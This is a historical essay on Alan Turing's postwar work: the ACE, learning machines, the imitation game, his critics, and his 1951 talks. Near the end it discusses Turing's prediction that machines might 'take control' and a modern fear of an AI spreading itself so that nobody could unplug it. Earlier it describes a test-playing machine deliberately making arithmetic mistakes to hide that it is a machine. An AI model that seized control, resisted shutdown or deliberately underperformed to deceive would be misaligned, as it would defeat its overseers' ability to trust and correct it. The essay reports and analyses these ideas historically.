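The committee approved the ACE unanimously, but the laboratory had no engineers to build it. Tom Flowers, the designer of Colossus, agreed to build it at the Post Office. Because of a backlog of telephone repairs, he could spare only two engineers, Allen Coombs and William Chandler. Turing added to the delay by revising the design, which had reached its seventh version by the end of 1946. Coombs remembered that on each visit the previous week's plan was out of date.

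In 1947 Harry Huskey, a visiting engineer from the ENIAC project, began building a small version of Turing's computer, which he called the Test Assembly. Turing ignored it. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, then gave the job to a new electronics group and stopped Huskey's work. The head of that group resigned in February 1948, and Womersley judged soon afterwards that the hardware was probably no further advanced than 18 months before. Turing had gone to Cambridge on leave in autumn 1947, and in May 1948 he resigned to join Max Newman at Manchester. On 21 June the Manchester "Baby" became the first electronic stored-program computer to run a program.

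Copeland and Proudfoot blame poor management. They point out that Coombs and Chandler later built MOSAIC, a large computer based on Turing's seventh version, almost unaided. It first ran in 1952 or early 1953, so the design was workable. Secrecy also did harm, because Turing could not tell Darwin what the two engineers had achieved with Colossus.

At the laboratory, Turing's former assistant James Wilkinson and his colleagues revived the Test Assembly as the Pilot ACE, which ran its first program on 10 May 1950. It had only a few per cent of the memory Turing had wanted, but for a time it was the fastest computer in the world. The laboratory spent two years making it more reliable, then put it into regular service. In 1954 it earned £24,000 from more than 80 jobs. The English Electric Company sold over 30 DEUCEs, a commercial version of the machine. A full-scale ACE followed in 1958, but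 its valves and mercury memory were already out of date.

### From chess to learning

Darwin thought that one ACE might do all the computing the country needed. In the ACE report, Turing was already considering other uses. He asked whether a machine could play chess, a question he had discussed with colleagues since 1941. He thought it would be easy to make one play badly. But he saw signs that it could display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes", and might then play very well. Copeland and Proudfoot suggest that he was thinking of searches guided by rules of thumb, which save time but can miss the best move.

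The subject reached the newspapers in the autumn of 1946, when Admiral Mountbatten gave a speech about electronic brains. *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, reported his claim that one of them could even play chess. Hartree, who had urged the committee to build the ACE, wrote to *The Times* to object to the term "electronic brain". He argued that such a machine could only follow the instructions that people had worked out for it. The *Daily Telegraph* then reported Turing's and Hartree's views together. Turing thought that in perhaps 30 years people would be able to put a question to the machine as easily as to another person. Hartree replied that the operator would always have to do a lot of thinking, and he warned that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism".

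In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves traces the dispute to different hopes for the computer. Hartree valued its speed and wanted to apply it to physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing was interested in biology and cognition.

At about the same time, Turing wrote to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that he cared more about making "models of the action of the brain" than about practical computing. He said that people would at first use the ACE in a disciplined way, and that it would be uncritical when anything went wrong and incapable of originality. But nothing in its construction required this. It could also try out variations in its behaviour and keep or reject them, as Ashby had suggested a machine might do.

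This claim rested on the universal machine of 1936. A brain might learn by growing new connections between its nerve cells, which a computer's circuits cannot do. But because the ACE could imitate any other machine, it could store a description of the nerve cells in memory and change that description. Turing therefore advised Ashby to experiment on the ACE instead of building a special machine. Ashby built one anyway. It was called the homeostat, and it was an electrical device that changed its own settings until it became stable. According to Archives Hub, Ashby later told Turing he thought the ACE could imitate the homeostat.

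Turing took the idea further in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. He conceded that users had so far treated computers as slaves, giving them only jobs that someone had thought out in detail. But he suggested that a machine might start with instruction tables that could modify themselves when there was good reason. In time the tables might change beyond recognition and still produce useful results, perhaps more efficiently. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master but added much more by his own work, and he thought one would have to call it intelligent. Hartree could still say that the machine was obeying its original instructions, but whoever wrote them would not have foreseen what it now did.

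A machine that beat an average chess player by following fixed rules would not have impressed Turing much. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience", he said. Letting the machine alter its own instructions provided the mechanism, but he admitted that this did not get very far. Such a machine still needs a way to distinguish good changes from bad ones, and room to store what it learns. Turing guessed that the brain holds about ten thousand million binary digits, and he hoped to make progress with a few million in a limited field such as chess. The ACE as he had designed it would have held about 200,000.

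### Allowing the machine to be wrong

Turing ended the lecture with an objection based on mathematical logic. His 1936 theorem implies that a machine that sorts the formulas of logic into provable and unprovable without error must sometimes give no answer. But a mathematician can look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula. The better-known version, based on Gödel's theorem, is that a mathematician can see the truth of a statement that a given formal system cannot prove.

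In reply, Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and their colleagues give them another chance. He said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. But the theorems, he argued, don't establish how much intelligence a fallible machine can show.

This reply is logically sound. Turing proved that no machine can answer every question about whether a formula is provable and always be right. Allowing mistakes removes the supposed proof that machine intelligence is impossible, but it does not make a machine intelligent. A stupid machine could answer every question by calling every formula provable.

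In 1948 Turing supported the argument with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. As a child, Gauss was asked to add 15 + 18 + 21 + ... + 54, noticed the equal steps and immediately wrote 483. Turing imagined him then being given a sum whose numbers begin 23 + 34 + 45 and rise by 11 each time, except that the ninth is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might use his short cut again and get the answer wrong by one. Duller children, adding one number at a time, would probably not make that mistake.

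Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who has argued that no computer can reproduce human understanding, replied to Turing in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He wrote that mathematicians make mistakes but can recognise and correct them, so his argument concerns what they can in principle establish beyond doubt. He argued that if a knowable, sound procedure produced all such results, mathematicians could see that it was sound. By Gödel's theorem, they could then also see the truth of a statement that the procedure could not establish.

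Machines can correct mistakes too, so this ability alone does not show that mathematicians can do more than machines. Suppose a machine starts by calling a formula unprovable, searches through all possible proofs, and changes its answer if it finds a proof of the formula. It will eventually be right about every formula, although nobody can always tell whether its current answer is final. Penrose therefore needs the stronger claim that mathematicians can know when their methods are free of error, and their record on this is mixed. Turing's supervisor, Alonzo Church, published a system of logic in the early 1930s that two of his students, Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser, proved inconsistent in 1935. Turing's reply holds unless Penrose can show that mathematicians can reliably tell when their methods are free of error.

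The reply also changed how Turing thought about intuition. In 1938 he had described it as often but not always right, and had left it outside the mechanical part of mathematics. In 1947 he treated its fallibility as a reason to think that a machine might do the same work. He no longer asked for an oracle that was always right, since a machine that guessed and learned from the results might be enough.

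### *Intelligent Machinery*

Turing spent his leave in Cambridge on this problem. Darwin explained in July 1947 that Turing had so far planned the ACE to do the work of the lower parts of the brain, and now wanted to see how much of the work of the higher parts a machine could do. Turing wrote a report on this called *Intelligent Machinery*. Copeland and Proudfoot date it to the summer of 1948, which is much more likely than the September 1947 date given by the editors who printed it in 1969. Turing's leave began only around September 1947, and one of those editors, Donald Michie, later recalled Turing's worry that the report was "A bit thin for a year's time off!" Darwin dismissed it as a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published it.

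In the report, Turing divided intelligence into discipline and initiative. A universal machine has perfect discipline, because it carries out any instructions exactly. Initiative is whatever else intelligence requires, and Turing proposed to find out what this "residue" is in people and copy it in machines.

Turing expected much of initiative to consist of search. A person looking for a number with some property can try one number after another or, more cleverly, look for a method that will produce it. Turing called this intellectual search. He compared it with evolutionary search, in which combinations of genes are selected for survival, and with cultural search, which a community carries out because people develop little intellectual power alone. The success of evolution encouraged him to think that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search". The bombe had already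 mechanized one such search.

The report also contains an early form of the imitation game. Two poor chess players, A and C, sit in separate rooms, and a third person, B, works out a machine's moves by following written rules. C plays either A or the machine and tries to tell which. Turing thought C might find this quite difficult, and said he had tried a similar experiment. He and the economist David Champernowne devised a set of chess rules in 1948, and Champernowne reported that his wife, a beginner, had lost to the rules. Turing used the test to support his view that intelligence is partly an "emotional concept". He thought that whether people call behaviour intelligent depends on their state of mind and training as well as on the behaviour, and that they are less inclined to do so once they can see how it works.

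### Training an unorganised machine

Turing considered two ways to produce initiative in a machine. One was to start with a disciplined machine and gradually let it make more choices. The other was to start with something like an infant's brain, which he took to be mostly unorganised, and educate it. For the second approach he invented unorganised machines, networks of simple units with mostly random connections.

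In the simplest kind of network, every unit is in state 0 or 1 and has two inputs, each from some unit in the network. At each tick of a central clock, every unit's state becomes 0 if both its inputs were 1, and 1 otherwise.

Take three units, A, B and C, each with inputs from the other two, and start with A at 1 and the others at 0. At the first tick, A becomes 1 − (0 × 0) = 1, while B and C each become 1 − (1 × 0) = 1. All three are now at 1, so at the next tick each becomes 1 − (1 × 1) = 0. Left alone, they would flash on and off together for ever. Now suppose that a trainer forces C to 0 just after the third tick:

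| Tick | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trainer sets C to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The flashing stops. A and B stay at 1 because C is at 0, and C stays at 0 because A and B are at 1. One brief interference has permanently changed the network's behaviour without changing its wiring.

Turing's second kind of network used this effect. Each connection contained a small circuit that either passed signals or blocked them, depending on its state, so a trainer could organise the network by opening some connections and closing others. Turing believed that a large enough network could become a universal machine in this way. But Copeland and Proudfoot note that he had no general procedure for deciding which connections to change.

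Turing did have a training rule for a third kind of machine, a modified Turing machine rather than a network. Its table of rules starts with many gaps. When the machine reaches a gap, it makes a random provisional entry and acts on it. A "pain" signal from the trainer cancels all the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. This lets the trainer shape the machine's behaviour without writing its rules.

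Turing tried this by hand on paper and turned one such machine, with an external memory, into a universal machine. But he called his method "perhaps a little disappointing", because it was not much like teaching a child. He first ran the machine for a long time under constant pain, which stopped it from learning anything, and watched what it did until he had worked out its hidden table. Only then did he use the signals to fix the entries he wanted. The trial did not produce initiative, but it showed that rewards and punishments can give a machine complete discipline, provided the teacher already knows how it works inside and what every rule should be.

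Turing wanted to continue this work on an electronic computer. He would program both the unorganised machine and its teacher, then check on them from time to time like an "inspector of schools". But when Manchester finally had a suitable machine in 1951, he instead used it to study how living things grow.

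## Why did Turing argue in public that machines could think?

### Manchester

Two engineers, Frederic Williams and Tom Kilburn, built the Manchester "Baby" and had it running about four months before Turing started work there. Turing designed the programming system for the larger machine developed from the Baby, and in 1950 he wrote the programmers' handbook for the commercial version, which the electrical firm Ferranti installed in February 1951.

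The Royal Society elected Turing a Fellow in 1951 for his 1936 work on computable numbers. In his theory of biological form, he showed that two chemicals that react with each other and spread at different speeds can turn a uniform tissue into a pattern of spots or stripes. He published the theory in 1952, the year his conviction ended his secret work. During his first three years at Manchester, he also took part in a public argument about whether machines could think.

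### The dispute of 1949

In June 1949 Hartree published *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, in which he repeated his 1946 protest against the term "electronic brain" and this time quoted the mathematician Ada Lovelace. In the 1840s she had described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". As Gonçalves points out in *Can machines think?*, Hartree left open the possibility of a machine that learned. He called it a "stimulating and exciting question", and said only that the machines of the time did not seem to have this ability.

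Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, said in a lecture in London on 9 June that he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. No mechanism, he said, could feel grief when its valves fused or be charmed by sex. *The Times* reported the lecture and asked the Manchester laboratory for a reply. Turing said he did not see why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He included sonnets, though he added that the best audience for a machine's sonnet would be another machine. A Benedictine monk wrote to the newspaper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research. The *British Medical Journal* wrote that Turing probably "did not mean this to be taken too seriously".

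On 27 October the two sides met at a seminar in Manchester's philosophy department. Copeland has edited the surviving rough notes as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had become professor of social studies, had circulated a paper that used Gödel's theorem to argue that people can solve problems machines cannot. Newman replied that a definite rule generates Gödel's unprovable statements, so a machine could generate them too. He thought it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper.

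Turing described a machine that, when it reached a contradiction, went back to look at what had led to it. Jefferson asked whether human beings do this kind of thing, and Turing answered, "Yes – mathematicians". The bombes had also worked by finding contradictions, but they were still secret, so Turing could not mention them.

Polanyi's main claim was that one can specify a machine completely, but not a mind. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said that nobody could discover the program inside even quite a simple machine, and that people are in the same position with the brain. Failing to find the brain's rules therefore doesn't show that it has none. Hodges, in *Turing Sources*, regards the seminar as a stimulus for the paper Turing published a year later in the philosophy journal *Mind*.

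### The imitation game

*Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing wrote that answering it from the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to settling it by opinion poll, so he replaced it with a question about a three-player game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He later gave the woman's part to a man, and most readers have taken the game to be between a machine and a person of either sex.

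Typed messages hide the players' voices and bodies but allow questions on almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, a player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. The player's answer, 105,621, is 100 too low. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

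Turing conceded that the imitation game is hard on machines, since a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking yet fail because it thinks very differently from a person. But he saw no need to worry about this if a machine could play well. He allowed only digital computers to play, which he thought a small restriction because they are universal, meaning that one with enough memory and speed can imitate any other machine that moves between distinct states. He was asking whether some imaginable computer could succeed, not whether any computer of 1950 could.

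Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. He also expected that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He saw no useful purpose in concealing these beliefs, and argued that conjectures were worth publishing because they "suggest useful lines of research".

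### Teaching a child machine

Someone would have to write an enormous program to fulfil the forecast. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. At that rate they would write 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50, or about 1.1 × 10⁹, digits. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

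Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that a fairly simple program would be enough. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the program and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change likely to fix it.

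In 1948 Turing had trained a machine with rewards and punishments alone, but he now explained why they could be only part of the teaching. If each signal means either "yes" or "no", it carries at most one bit of information, so a pupil cannot receive more bits than the number of signals the teacher sends. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

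The teacher therefore also needs a language for giving the machine orders. Turing sketched a machine with a built-in system of logic. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine stores the fact that the teacher has said this. It also stores the fact that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it derives the instruction to do its homework. It is built to carry out any instruction it has classed as well established.

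Turing argued that learning changes only a machine's temporary rules, while its basic rules stay fixed. This was his answer to the apparent paradox of a machine changing its own rules when those rules ought to determine everything it does. The teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the machine.

### Replies to the critics

Turing's best answer to Hartree was that if a teacher cannot tell what a trained machine will do, it is misleading to say that the machine does only what people know how to order. His reply to the claim that machines never surprise anyone was weaker. He said that they often surprised him, but admitted that this was largely because he calculated carelessly. He also made the sounder point that someone who knows a set of facts does not automatically know everything that follows from them.

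Turing argued against Jefferson that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. People avoid this conclusion through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such a machine "an easy contrivance".

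The example shows that people ordinarily judge understanding by what someone says. It does not fully meet Jefferson's demand that feelings cause the sonnet, because the same answers might have another cause. With other people, we can also reason from the fact that they have brains and bodies like ours. Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve that mystery before answering his question about the game.

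Turing also answered a version of Polanyi's distinction between minds and machines, the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they should do. He replied that this confuses rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, with laws of nature that govern the body. People may obey such laws even without a complete set of rules for how to act. To show how hard the laws might be to find, he had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these results to predict the next one.

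Turing answered the argument from Gödel's theorem by repeating his point that people make mistakes too. He added that a person who catches one machine out has beaten only that machine, and that other machines might be cleverer than the person.

Turing answered nine objections. The one that now looks strangest is that people might have telepathy and machines might not. Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming", but later research has not supported that judgement. He suggested putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room".

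### Why conversation instead of chess?

In 1948 Turing had based his test on chess. Gonçalves argues that he changed it because of the seminar and Jefferson's lecture. In Gonçalves's account, Polanyi dismissed chess because its rules can be specified, so a machine can play it, and Turing realised that chess would not impress philosophers. Jefferson's lecture suggested an alternative, because in it Jefferson had not only demanded a sonnet but also described René Descartes's 1637 proposal to use conversation to distinguish people from machines.

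There is good evidence that Jefferson influenced Turing. Turing quoted Jefferson's lecture, and his copy has heavy pencil marks beside the demand for a sonnet and the passage on Descartes. The evidence for Polanyi's influence is much weaker. The seminar notes do not mention chess. Gonçalves relies on Polanyi's 1958 book, which says that Turing described at the seminar a machine that keeps adding Gödel's unprovable statements to its axioms. Polanyi's remark about chess comes two sentences later, and he does not say that he or Turing made it at the seminar. The notes are incomplete, so the two men may have discussed chess there, but this is a guess. Gonçalves also says that the notes show no exchange between Jefferson and Turing, but they include one about mathematicians.

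Turing was interested in conversation before the dispute began. In 1946 he imagined people asking a machine questions. In 1948 he called learning languages "the most human" of the activities he was considering, but feared that it depended too much on sense organs and movement. He also remained interested in chess, and the 1950 paper ends by recommending that researchers try both chess and teaching a machine English.

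Gonçalves also traces the man and woman in the game to Jefferson, who had said that sex hormones produce peculiar behaviour and that a mechanical tortoise would disappoint a real one as a mate. Gonçalves thinks Turing was showing that one can imitate a sex without having its hormones. That passage is not one of the two that Turing marked. In his introduction to the 1950 paper, Copeland offers a simpler explanation, that the game between a man and a woman sets the score the machine has to match.

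### Did Turing mean it as a real test?

The philosophers Daniel Dennett, James Moor and Copeland all treat the game as a real test of thinking. Dennett wrote in 1984 that it was "plenty strong enough". But in 1997, after taking part in a contest based on the game, he complained that it was "too difficult for the real world". Copeland insists that Turing was not defining thinking. Success in the game may be enough to show that a machine thinks, but a thinking machine could still fail.

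In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a machine could in principle pass Turing's test by looking up every reply in a table of all possible conversations, and that such a machine would not be thinking. This example would refute a definition of thinking, which has to hold in every conceivable case, but Copeland answers that Turing needed only a test that works in the actual world, where nobody could build the table. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, cites a calculation by Stuart Shieber that supports this answer. Even with the whole known universe as its memory, such a machine could keep up a conversation for less than a minute.

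Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and only doctoral student, recalled that Turing intended "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". Turing wanted people to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. He wrote the paper quickly and read passages aloud to Gandy "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle".

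Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, concludes that Turing's imitation game was never meant for practical use. He points out that Turing never said how many interrogators a trial would need and kept changing the players: a man and a woman, a machine and a woman, a machine and a man, and two machines. The physicist Ernst Mach had called this kind of variation the basic method of thought experiments.

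But Turing specified a storage capacity, a time limit and a success rate. He also wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he meant the game only to be imagined. Gandy's recollection does not rule out a real test, since Turing could have used a future experiment to persuade people in the present. No machine could play the game in 1950, so it was useful mainly in argument, because critics had to say what difference an interrogator would notice.

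In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when they told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, interrogators judged it to be the human in 73 per cent of five-minute games. At a Royal Society meeting that October to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's 1950 paper, several researchers proposed abandoning the test and evaluating AI systems for safety and specific useful abilities instead. Gonçalves thinks language models fulfil Turing's idea in an important respect, because they learn from experience, although they use far more energy than the child's brain that Turing took as his model.

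### The talks of 1951

On 15 May 1951 Turing gave the third of five talks by British computer pioneers on the BBC's Third Programme, a radio service for serious music, literature and discussion. A typical broadcast on the service had about 90,000 listeners, according to Allan Jones's *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (2004). Hartree, who spoke first, again endorsed Lovelace's remark. Newman had reservations about it because even the author of a moderately long program may be unable to predict what it will do. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing agreed that a machine can do only what people order it to do, but argued that they need not know what their orders will lead to, just as a person can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates.

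Turing's main argument came from the universal machine. If the brain is a machine whose behaviour can, in principle, be calculated, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing admitted that the argument's assumptions could be challenged. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes it impossible, even in theory, to predict the brain's behaviour in this way. The computer would also probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as Manchester's, and nobody knew how to program it. A reviewer in the BBC's magazine, *The Listener*, complained that saying a machine thinks defines thought as mechanical. Turing's argument does depend on that assumption, which he had stated openly.

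Turing suspected that most opponents rejected the idea because they disliked it. He warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people could control it by turning off the power, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He thought this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

He went further in "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", which the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/4* lists as a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester in about 1951. He asked his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken, since there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Because the machines would not die and could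 sharpen their wits by talking to each other, he argued that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872.

Some people now read this as a straightforward warning. *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, in Information Age, presents the sentence alongside the nephew's fear that nobody could unplug a system able to spread itself across a network. Gonçalves instead reads it as serious irony, directed at people who took their own superiority for granted, especially intellectuals in positions of power. He connects it with Turing's 1947 lecture, which predicted that a computer was liable to replace its "masters", the people who planned its work. Turing said they might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

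The reference to Butler and the jokes about intellectuals support Gonçalves's reading of the tone as ironic. But Turing was still making a serious prediction. He gave reasons for it, and in the more sober BBC talk he said that the prospect "can give us anxiety". Gonçalves also suggests that Turing hoped intelligent machines would spread power more evenly. There is less evidence for this, because in these lectures Turing said who would resist the machines but not who should benefit from them.
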